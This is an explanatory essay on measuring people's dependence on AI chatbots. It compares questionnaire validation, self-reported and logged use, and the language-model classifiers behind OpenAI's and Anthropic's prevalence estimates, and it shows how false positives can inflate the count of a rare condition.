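*Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025) set a more demanding test for a scale that measures companionship with an AI without assuming that the companionship is harmful. Banks predicted which other measures would correlate with each aspect of companionship. For example, people who use an AI mainly because it is efficient should score lower, and people who see it as having a mind should score higher. Participants had to paste in two conversations to show that they had an AI companion, and Banks repeated the checks on a second sample of 249. A dependence scale that correlated almost perfectly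 with this one would be measuring companionship.

### "Addicted" to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual tests can rule out little. They took questions from four well-known social media scales, replaced references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends", and followed the standard procedure with 807 participants, mostly from the UK.

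The resulting scale did well. Its questions formed three factors, with a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.08, a much better fit than the Turkish ChatGPT scale had. When 313 people answered again four weeks later, the correlations between their earlier and later scores on the three factors ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. Higher scores also went with extraversion, neuroticism and some kinds of risk-taking, which a researcher looking for a new addiction might see as encouraging.

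Satchell and colleagues then calculated how many participants would count as addicted to their friends. Following a rule from research on Facebook addiction, they included anyone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the 37 questions. 558 people (69%) met this criterion. When they required such an answer to every question, only five people (0.62%) qualified. The first count was over a hundred times higher than the second, although both were based on the same answers.

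The lenient rule counts so many people because it gives every question the same weight. One of the three factors had 20 questions about things like often thinking about time spent with friends, and the average answer was above the midpoint. Since 19 answers were enough to qualify, someone could count as addicted without reporting any disruption to their life. Questions about disruption, such as whether time with friends had hurt someone's job or studies, got much lower scores.

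The study was deliberately satirical, but if a scale for a disorder that nobody believes in can pass the usual tests, passing them is weak evidence that any other disorder is real. This doesn't prove that social media addiction or AI dependence is imaginary, because a question that is a poor sign of trouble when asked about friends can still be a good one when asked about alcohol.

### How the choice of scale changes the count

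Gaming research has the same problem with real diagnoses. A review of gaming disorder among young adults found that the choice of questionnaire strongly affected the rate, according to PsyPost. Questionnaires based on the DSM-5 tended to give higher rates. Samples that mixed gamers with other people gave a lower estimate, of 5.47%.

Studies differ in both whom they recruit and what they ask, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the questionnaire. Researchers can isolate this effect by giving several questionnaires to the same people. Even questionnaires with almost identical content can produce different counts of dependent people if one requires five out of nine symptoms and another requires damage to daily life.

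AI researchers find it even harder to choose a cut-off score, because they have no official diagnosis to match. Clinicians could interview a group of users without seeing their scores, and researchers could then find the score that best separates those who need help from those who don't. Using the midpoint of the answer scale is much easier, but the midpoint isn't based on who needs help. Even a well-chosen cut-off overcounts dependent users when dependence is rare.

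### Comparing groups and predicting harm

Two groups may score differently only because they understand the questions differently. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether people turn to AI before trying a task themselves. Computing students whose course requires AI might agree more often than history students who are equally dependent. Tests of measurement invariance check for this kind of distortion. Comparing averages requires a demanding form called scalar invariance, which means that people with the same underlying level of dependence tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to.

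Goh established scalar invariance between men and women and between participants from the United States and Singapore. Chen and colleagues mention invariance tests in a heading but report no results. They then say that men are more dependent than women on all four parts of CAIDS. That may be true, but without test results, the difference could also come from how men and women answer the questions. Even a questionnaire that passes invariance tests can include questions that mislead everyone equally.

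The most important test is whether scores predict later harm. In a sample of 892 students, those with higher CAIDS scores slept worse, had more trouble with friends, family and studies, and were more depressed and anxious. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often students used AI, which suggests that the scale measures something other than the amount of use.

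Chen and colleagues say that CAIDS "predicted" these problems, but they measured everything at the same time. Students who were already depressed may have turned to AI, or may describe everything in their lives more negatively. Some of the link also comes from overlapping questions, because CAIDS has questions about conflict in relationships and the measure of everyday difficulties has questions about trouble with friends and family.

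| Scale | What it covers | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (Turkish version) | Addiction symptoms, one score | Alpha of 0.91 | One-factor model fits badly |
| CAIDS | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact | Structure held up in a new sample of 687 | No invariance results, and "uncontrollability" includes signs of keen use |
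| LLM-D12 (Spanish version) | Reliance for tasks, reliance for company | Two factors fit far better than one | No questions about failed attempts to cut down |
| Goh's scale | Preoccupation, withdrawal, negative consequences | Scalar invariance and good consistency on retesting | Agreement shown with another AI addiction scale |

### People who call themselves dependent

The questionnaires are very uncertain, and their results often disagree with what people say when asked directly whether they are dependent.

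Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but even this group tended to disagree with the statements on the existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else. When asked if they would be unable to bear losing access, both groups had a median of 1 out of 5.

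Their accounts help to explain this. They described asking a chatbot before thinking about a problem, getting it to do their schoolwork, and needing to consult it before making a decision. One programmer now spent more time reviewing code than writing it and felt their skills fading. Another participant had chatbots do whole assignments and barely read the questions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship. Most of the accounts sound like overreliance, and questions about craving and emotional need are badly suited to detecting it. The scoping review by Dagnino and colleagues found the same mismatch between questions and definitions.

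Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink the scales, starting from users' experiences. That seems right for overreliance, but the existing questions had some value. Answers to the seven dependence questions that clearly separated the two groups had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 with self-rated dependence. The questions roughly ranked people by how dependent they felt, but were much worse at identifying the people who would call themselves dependent.

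In contrast, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025) that many social media users wrongly believe they are addicted. They asked 380 American Instagram users about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict, according to Nautilus. To Vima reported an especially wide gap between perceived addiction and symptoms among TikTok users, 59% of whom felt addicted while only 9% had worrying symptoms. The newspaper also reported that the researchers found 4,383 articles describing social media use as an addiction and 50 describing it as a habit.

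The label "addiction" may itself do some harm. People who thought of their use as an addiction blamed both themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). A careless survey about "AI addiction" could have a similar effect on people who merely have a habit.

Both studies found that more people call themselves dependent than have the symptoms on a questionnaire. Anderson and Wood conclude that users overestimate their addiction, while Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are missing something. The gap alone can't settle who is right, and they could both be right if TikTok users are mistaking a habit for an addiction while students who hand their homework to a chatbot are noticing a real loss of skill. People may also call themselves dependent on a chatbot in the ordinary sense, as they might depend on a car. Self-labels are therefore a poor way to count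 cases of dependence, though they are a good reason to ask people more questions.

### Why researchers still use questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap, so researchers can reach many people quickly. Chen and colleagues got 1,081 usable responses by handing CAIDS to whole classes. A clinical interview with each student would have cost far more and would probably have discouraged many of them from taking part.

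Questionnaires can also record experiences that leave little trace elsewhere. A log can show that someone opened a chatbot at two in the morning, but not that they were miserable about it and had promised themselves to stop. Doctors likewise rely on what patients tell them about pain or low mood. Self-reports and logs often disagree about how long people spend on a device, which is a reason to stop asking people about minutes but not about how they feel.

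### The minimum tests

A scale for AI dependence should pass at least these tests before researchers use it to count people:

- **Content:** The questions cover one named kind of dependence, or give a separate score for each kind. The developers have interviewed keen users without problems as well as people who are struggling.
- **Structure:** The proposed factors fit the answers of a new group of people, by standards that the researchers chose beforehand, and fit better than plausible alternatives.
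- **Consistency:** People whose circumstances haven't changed get similar scores a few weeks apart. A high alpha is not a substitute.
- **Distinctness:** The score is clearly different from measures of enthusiasm, time spent, depression and general internet addiction.
- **Comparability:** The scale passes invariance tests for any groups or languages that researchers want to compare.
- **Cut-off:** Clinicians who don't know the scores have interviewed some of the users, and the cut-off separates those with functional impairment from those without it. Researchers also report how the count changes with a stricter or more lenient cut-off.
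- **Prediction:** High scores forecast later harm, recorded by some means other than the same questionnaire, better than hours of use and existing distress do.

The Turkish ChatGPT scale fails the test of structure. It also hasn't passed the test of prediction, and neither have CAIDS and the Spanish LLM-D12, because all three validation studies measured scores and outcomes at the same time.

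## Measuring use with logs instead of self-report

Researchers need questionnaires to find out how people feel about their AI use, but phones and AI companies automatically log how long people spend using AI. These logs are much more accurate than people's own estimates of that time, but they have gaps.

### How estimates compare with logs

The best evidence comes from a preregistered meta-analysis, meaning the researchers published their plan before combining the results of earlier studies. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) screened 12,132 search results and found 47 papers and datasets that had both self-reports and logs. From these they took 106 correlations with logged use, 66 for estimates of use and 40 for problematic-use scales. They also compared average estimates with average logged use.

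| Comparison | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated use and logged use | 66 correlations, 52,007 people | 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42) |
| Problematic-use score and logged use | 40 correlations, 5,552 people | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.29) |
| Average estimate and average logged use | 49 comparisons, 17,523 people | Within 5% of each other in 3 comparisons (6%) |

People's estimates of their own use shared only 14% of their variation with logged use, and problematic-use scores shared 6%. Of the 46 average estimates that were off by more than 5%, half were too high and half too low, so researchers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed percentage. An average can also be accurate when individual estimates are far off, for example if one person guesses two hours too many and another two hours too few.

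Problematic-use scales correlate only weakly with logged use (0.25), so a high score is poor evidence of heavy use. But this correlation can't show whether the scales are valid measures of dependence, because even a good measure of dependence shouldn't closely match hours of use.

Nearly all the estimates in the meta-analysis were for phones or social media, and none were for chatbots. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a small master's thesis, compared survey answers from 24 people with logs from 24 donors, without matching individuals across the two groups. The amount of use was similar in both groups. But paragraph-long prompts were much more common in the survey answers, while the logs contained many more one-line prompts and a wider range of tasks.

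People may also forget that they used AI at all. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied workers on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. When asked directly, 11% of the workers said they had ever used AI to help complete a study, but the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users showed that 68% had. Embarrassment probably explains little of this gap, because an indirect method that hid individual answers gave only 14%.

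These were different groups, but about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole survey group should have said yes. The donors may be unusual because they had each completed about 1,700 studies, which gave them many chances to use AI. They used it in only 1% of those studies, which would make the use easy to forget.

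### Random error hides real associations

Some errors in people's estimates are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with anything else in the study. Random error makes associations look weaker than they are. If researchers know the reliability of both measures, they can calculate by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

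Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and well-being is −0.10. If self-reported use has a reliability of 0.4 and the well-being questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, measurement error multiplies the correlation by the square root of 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.57. Researchers should therefore expect to observe a correlation of about −0.06. They would need about 2,450 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 780 for a correlation of −0.10.

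The reliability may be lower than 0.4. If logs were perfect and all errors in estimates were random, the pooled correlation of 0.38 would imply a reliability of 0.38², or 0.14. The observed correlation would then be about −0.03. Logs contain errors too, so the true reliability is probably higher than 0.14.

Noisy estimates of use make it hard to interpret a study that finds no effect. In the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues found that participants' reported daily use made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. Daily use may not matter, or the reports may have been too inaccurate to show that it does. Participants with older accounts did benefit more, and account age is probably easier to remember than minutes per day.

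### Error related to distress can create false ones

If everyone overestimates their use by half an hour, the average is wrong but correlations stay the same. The problem is more serious when unhappy people overestimate more than others do.

A modest bias in self-reports could make distress and chatbot use look correlated even if they were unrelated. In a hypothetical example where they are unrelated, actual daily use has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one hour, and so does the random error in people's estimates. People also overestimate their use by 15 minutes for every standard deviation of distress. The correlation between distress and reported use is then 0.25 / √(1² + 1² + 0.25²), or 0.17. This is larger than the usual correlation between social media use and lower well-being, which *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use* (Johannes, Nguyen and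 colleagues, 2021) puts at about 0.10.

There is some evidence that the size of the error depends on distress. Craig Sewall and colleagues found in 2020 that errors in people's estimates were related to their depression and to how much they used their devices. Sewall and Parry followed this up with 325 iPhone users in *The role of depression in the discrepancy* (2021). Johannes and colleagues summarise the two studies as linking larger discrepancies to more depression but also, oddly, to higher life satisfaction. If depressed people guess too high as often as too low, their errors add noise and weaken the association between reported use and depression instead of inflating it.

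People's opinions of a technology may also affect their estimates of how much they use it. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) found that among people who thought Facebook was bad, those who spent more time on it had lower well-being. Beliefs affected the link between time and well-being more when people reported their own time than when the researchers used Facebook's server logs. Alarming news about AI addiction could similarly affect the survey answers of worried users.

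Johannes and colleagues found no such bias when they compared daily estimates with phone logs for 96 students over five days. The students tended to overestimate their social media use, but the size of the error was unrelated to their personality, daily mood or well-being. The researchers therefore warned against dismissing self-reports before finding out what kind of error they contain. However, one day is easier to remember than a typical week, and 96 people are enough to detect only fairly large differences between personalities.

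The strongest contrast between questionnaires and logs comes from Shaw, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Smartphone "Use"*. In the larger of their two studies, 199 iPhone users filled in a smartphone addiction scale, estimated their daily use and copied their actual use from Apple's Screen Time feature. Shaw and colleagues then compared how strongly each measure correlated with symptoms of poor mental health:

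| Measure | Anxiety | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone addiction scale | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Estimated hours | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Logged hours | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Self-reported estimates of use correlated slightly more strongly with distress than the logs did, but the differences weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that misremembered hours inflate the link. The addiction scale's correlation with distress differed clearly from those of both time measures.

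The 50 participants at high risk of both anxiety and depression used their phones for 4.7 hours a day, while the 124 at low risk of both used theirs for 4.4 hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the high-risk group scored much higher on the addiction scale. A researcher who treated the scale as a measure of use would wrongly conclude that distressed people used their phones much more.

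Shaw and colleagues concluded that addressing people's worries about their phones would probably help their mental health more than reducing phone use. Their data can't establish this, because unhappy people may judge their habits more harshly, and some may really have lost control without spending more time on their phones than other people do.

### What the logs leave out

Logged time can't distinguish between Marta, Deniz and Owen, the invented users who each spent three hours a day with a chatbot for different reasons. Reading their conversations would reveal some of those reasons but would give them less privacy.

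Logs can also mismeasure time. Facebook counts a person as active while its app is on the screen, even if they are looking elsewhere. Parry and colleagues warn that some tools count background activity as use.

A single company's log also misses people's use of other companies' services. Of the ChatGPT users who donated their histories to Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. If someone's time on ChatGPT falls from three hours a day to one, OpenAI's records alone could not show whether they cut down on AI or moved to a companion app.

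Tracking people's web browsing covers more companies but has other gaps. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million website visits, in which AI made up less than 1% of most people's browsing. That doesn't mean few people rely on AI. Pew Research Center, which has also tracked AI-related browsing, says its method covers only web browsers and may miss work computers and other untracked devices.

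Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make usage time even harder to interpret. A programmer might spend two minutes giving an agent a job that takes it six hours overnight. In the logs, this could look like two minutes of use or six hours of late-night use, depending on whether they count the programmer's activity or the agent's. Neither figure shows whether the programmer could still do the job without the agent.

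### Joining company logs to surveys

Logs and questionnaires cover different things, so the obvious solution is to collect both from the same people. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers to four weeks of server logs (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019, *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*).

The researchers counted use as problematic if a person reported both a serious negative effect (on sleep, relationships, work, school or life overall) and a problem with control or preoccupation. After weighting, 3.1% of users met this definition. The researchers then compared these users with others of similar age, gender, number of friends and length of membership.

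People with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than other users and had a larger share of their sessions late at night. They also sent 62.7% more messages and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. They rated their time there as more valuable than other users did, which suggests that problematic use is not simply a dislike of Facebook.

Time spent on Facebook was still a poor way to identify users with problematic use. The 21.6% difference in time between the two groups was only 0.28 standard deviations. If time follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, we can estimate what would happen if Facebook flagged everyone who spent more time than 90% of unaffected users. Among 10,000 users, it would catch about 49 of the 310 with problematic use and wrongly flag 969 others. Fewer than 5% of the people it flagged would have problematic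 use, compared with 3.1% of users overall.

Cheng and colleagues called 3.1% an upper bound because stricter definitions would give a lower figure. But the share of people with a problem could still be higher, because the survey missed everyone who had quit Facebook for good, and losing sleep "sometimes" did not meet the sleep threshold. The definition could also include the wrong people. Strong concern about missing posts was enough to meet the control requirement, so someone could qualify while feeling in complete control of their time.

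Facebook later tried a broader definition of problematic use in an internal study. In its published comments on that work, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta acknowledged that this would by definition produce a higher percentage of problematic users, and that some behaviours linked to problematic use might only reflect heavier use, because people who are on Facebook more join more groups and get more notifications whether or not they have a problem. Meta had an interest in playing down its findings, but this second objection is sound and applies equally to chatbot logs.

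Three Facebook employees wrote the 2019 study and analyzed the data on the company's servers. Game publishers have instead shared telemetry, their automatic records of play, with researchers at Oxford, including for a 2022 study by Vuorre and colleagues. If AI companies did the same, outside researchers could choose what to study and publish findings the companies disliked. The companies would still decide what to record, and researchers would still need a survey to find out who was struggling.

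Researchers can also get chatbot logs without a company's help. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT data, then donated it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and asked them to upload their conversations. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service for longer, confided more in the chatbot or had lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for this by modelling each person's chance of donating. Without such an adjustment, donated logs can bring back the distress-related bias they were meant to remove.

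### Chatbot log features that might indicate dependence

Some patterns in a log may be more informative than total time. Each also has explanations other than dependence, so researchers would have to check it against evidence from outside the log.

| Feature | Why it might matter | Innocent explanations | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | The person may be losing sleep | Shift work, a new baby, an agent running overnight | Record sleep separately, and ask the next morning whether they stayed up later than they wanted |
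| Deleting an app or account, then returning | They may have tried to cut down and failed | Privacy worries, a full phone, a planned break | Ask for the reason when they leave, and ask when they return whether they had meant to stay away |
| Continuing past a limit they set themselves | They may be acting against their own earlier decision | Urgent work, an unrealistic limit | Ask at the time whether they want to continue, and check weeks later whether they have managed to cut down |
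| Narrowing of topics | One preoccupation may be crowding out other interests | Exams, an illness, using another chatbot for everything else | Interview the person, and someone who knows them, about their activities over the same months |

Night use is the easiest of these to measure, but the evidence linking it to depression is mixed. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression did 14.2% of their chatting between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for others. The researchers couldn't tell why, but the possible reasons they suggested included insomnia, loneliness and shift work. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that night-time phone use was associated with more depression in some studies and less in others.

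Continuing past a self-imposed limit is probably the most promising sign of compulsive use, because the log records both the person's intention and what they did next. But it can identify only people who set limits, so it misses anyone who has given up trying. Returning after deletion is harder to interpret. In the Facebook study, people with and without problematic use gave similar reasons for deactivating their accounts. Chatbot users can also delete one app and carry on in another, which would look like successfully quitting.

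To detect a narrowing of topics, researchers would have to classify conversations by topic, which introduces errors. They would also need several months of data, since a student who talks only about chemistry in May might return to a wider range of topics by July.

Before using one of these features to identify dependence, researchers should test it on new users and compare people with the same total hours. Otherwise they may only rediscover that heavy users do more of everything. They should also check the feature against interviews or observed harm, because checking it only against a dependence questionnaire would be circular.

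## Counting affected users from their conversations

What people type to a chatbot might show whether they enjoy it or can't stop using it, which a log of their hours can't show. AI companies store these conversations, and some now use language models to label them for signs of dependence. This lets a company estimate how many users are affected without surveying them. But the signs are so rare that wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of conversations can account for most or all of the count.

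### From a written definition to a percentage

A company starts by writing a taxonomy, a guide that describes the signs of a problem and gives examples. Experts review the guide and use it to label some conversations. Engineers then turn the guide into instructions for a language model, called the classifier. They compare its labels with the experts' labels, then run it on a large sample of real conversations and calculate the share it flags.

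That share depends heavily on whether the company counts messages, conversations or users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and the company counts a user as affected if any of their messages that week are flagged. An unaffected user who sends 100 messages has about a 1% chance of being counted, and one who sends 1,000 has almost a 10% chance. Real errors are less evenly spread, because a novelist who writes love scenes may be flagged repeatedly while most people never are. Even so, this rule tends to make heavy users look dependent.

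### OpenAI's estimate

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

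It is unclear how many of these people have a problem. OpenAI's taxonomy includes harm in its definition of emotional reliance, which is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But the company describes the 0.15% only as showing signs of heightened attachment. Deniz, the invented user who talks to his AI companion every evening and also sees his friends every week, could fit that description without meeting the taxonomy's definition.

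OpenAI also warned of a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the classifier flags. To catch a useful share of the real cases, the company has to accept some false positives, which it compared to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish the precision or recall behind its estimates, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.2 million are false positives.

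OpenAI added that its estimates might change materially as it refined its taxonomies and methods, and that later figures might not be comparable. If it reported 0.10% next year, that could mean that fewer users were attached to ChatGPT or that OpenAI had changed the definition.

### What 74% agreement is worth

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses to difficult conversations, and reported that they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These ratings were about the chatbot's behaviour, so they don't show whether clinicians would agree on which users are emotionally reliant.

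Even for the responses, 74% (the middle of the range) is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two clinicians each judge half the responses undesirable, they would both say "undesirable" 25% of the time by chance and both say "desirable" another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 74% of responses, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.48, which is moderate.

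If each clinician judges a fifth of the responses undesirable, chance agreement rises to 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. The same 74% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19, which is poor. OpenAI did not report how often its clinicians judged a response undesirable, so either kappa is possible.

Raw agreement is even less informative when a label is rare. If two experts each picked 0.15% of users at random and called them emotionally reliant, they would still agree on 99.7% of users.

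### The OpenAI and MIT classifiers

An earlier study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), is easier to inspect because the researchers published their classifiers' instructions. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to look for 25 emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. They also ran a randomised trial.

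Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and language about self-esteem. Twenty narrower ones covered specific behaviors, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. To save computation, the team ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation.

Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never set off most of the classifiers for these cues, while a small number set off some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. An average across the sample would hide this group. But the researchers chose everyone in the sample for their heavy use, so the results can't show how common such users are among all ChatGPT users.

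Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and described the results as statistics about patterns of use, not precise descriptions of individual conversations. They also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of dependence, affection and support-seeking. This is good evidence that the labels are related to felt attachment, but it isn't evidence of harm. The 400 users had also chosen to answer a pop-up survey, and they chatted mostly in English.

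Some of the classifiers label the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. If a company released a model that used more pet names, these classifiers would flag more conversations even if users behaved as before.

### Anthropic's count

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", which covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They expected four factors to make this more likely, including attachment and "reliance and dependency", but stressed that these factors are not themselves disempowerment.

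The classifier rated each factor as none, mild, moderate or severe. Attachment is moderate when a user starts to prefer the AI to people for emotional needs, and severe when their identity or self-worth depends on the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you." Reliance is moderate when a user struggles to function without the AI, and severe when they cannot.

The instructions for rating reliance avoid a mistake common in questionnaires by not counting long conversations, frequent use or a strong liking for the AI as evidence of dependency. The classifier is also instructed to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable. But the severe level still mixes several problems, since it includes people who say they are addicted, people who no longer trust their own judgment and people in a crisis who refuse all other help.

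Anthropic reported severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500. At the second rate, about 600 of the 1.5 million conversations showed severe reliance. Including moderate cases raises the count more than sixfold, to the 3,850 conversations that Sharma and colleagues found.

A sample this large makes the rates look precise. If sampling were the only source of error, the figure of 600 would be accurate to within about 8%. Errors by the classifiers could be much larger, and the evidence about them is thin:

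- A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, which left about 7% of the total. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 9% of those with at least one moderate or severe factor. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the labels for that test, so the 9% doesn't include cases that both models missed.
- To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time, and was within one level 96% of the time. But the published rates count only severe cases, so an error of one level can be enough to move a conversation into or out of the count.
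- The 50 conversations were in English and came from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers deliberately included extra severe cases, which helps to test whether the model recognises them but not how often it raises a false alarm in ordinary use.

Fifty conversations are far too few to measure a small false-positive rate. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the model had flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. A 6% rate among the 7% of conversations that passed the screening would falsely flag about 0.4% of all conversations, ten times the reported rate of severe reliance. The real error rate is probably much lower, but this test can't show that.

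Sharma and colleagues found one kind of false positive by reading summaries of flagged conversations. A classifier for users who treat the AI as an authority had also flagged people who instead made Claude call them "Master". The researchers say their results give a broad picture and should not be treated as high-precision estimates.

| | OpenAI | Phang and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
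| What they counted | Weekly users and messages | Conversations, grouped by user | Conversations |
| What they looked for | Heightened emotional attachment | 25 emotional cues | Seven factors, rated from none to severe |
| Main result | 0.15% of users, 0.03% of messages | Cues concentrated in a few heavy users | Severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500 |
| Published evidence on accuracy | No error rates | Comparison with survey answers from about 400 users | 50 conversations rated by one person |

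Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people, so Anthropic's rate of 1 in 1,200 (about 0.08%) doesn't mean that attachment is half as common on Claude as on ChatGPT. The roughly 1,250 conversations with severe attachment could have come from 1,250 people or from 100 people who chat constantly. A very attached user might also reveal the attachment in only one of fifty conversations.

### How false positives swamp a rare condition

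Suppose a company has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are dependent. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for a medical test.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 999 | 2,199 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 997,501 | 997,801 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The company would flag about 2,200 people, and only 55% of them would be dependent. It would report a prevalence of 0.22%, almost 50% higher than the true figure. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 11,200 people, and only 11% of them would be dependent.

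A false-positive rate of 0.15% would produce a reported prevalence of 0.15% even if no users were dependent. OpenAI's 0.15% may still include real cases, and Reddit users' descriptions of failing to quit chatbots suggest that some exist. But without a published false-positive rate, the figure can't show how many there are.

Addiction researchers have faced this problem for years. In *The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys*, a response to Joël Billieux and colleagues' paper on overpathologizing everyday life, Maraz, Király and Demetrovics (2015) calculated that only 24% of people who score positive on a well-known compulsive buying scale would be compulsive buyers. For a clinically tested internet addiction scale, the share was 8.9%. They concluded that a survey can identify people worth examining, but only an interview can establish that someone's behaviour is pathological.

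The 8.9% is probably too pessimistic. The scale's developers had tested it on people seeking treatment, and it wrongly flagged 17.6% of those who were not addicted. Maraz and colleagues combined this error rate with a prevalence of 2.1% from a population survey that used the same scale. But a test that wrongly flags 17.6% of people who are not addicted can't flag only 2.1% of the general population. Unless the survey used a stricter cut-off, the scale must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of ordinary people than of people seeking treatment. Similarly, an AI classifier's error rate measured on difficult cases may be badly wrong for everyday conversations.

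### Correcting the count

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct its estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The flagged share consists of affected people whom the classifier catches and unaffected people whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

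prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0022 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), which gives back the true 0.15%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction whenever a language model does the labelling. It shows that an uncorrected count is too high when the condition is rare and too low when it is common. For the classifier in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of about 0.5%, and the company overcounts at any prevalence below that.

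The correction is only as good as the estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.15% of users:

| False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19% |
| 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.15% | 0% |
| 0.20% | −0.06%, which is impossible |

To use this table, the company would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. If experts confirmed that 1,000 users were unaffected and the classifier had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 100,000 unaffected users. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled cases are enough, but the classifier flags 30% of cases and the resulting interval is almost ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be fine for comparing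 chatbots' answers, but it is useless for estimating how many users have a condition that affects one person in 700.

Classifier errors can also mislead a company that compares two of its own models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a comparison can be biased if the classifier's error rates differ between the models. Suppose that a new chatbot uses less affectionate language, and that this cuts the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.05%. If 0.15% of users are dependent under both models and sensitivity stays at 80%, the flagged share falls from 0.22% to 0.17%. The company could then announce that it had reduced dependence by almost a quarter, even though the share of dependent users had not changed.

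### What people don't tell a chatbot

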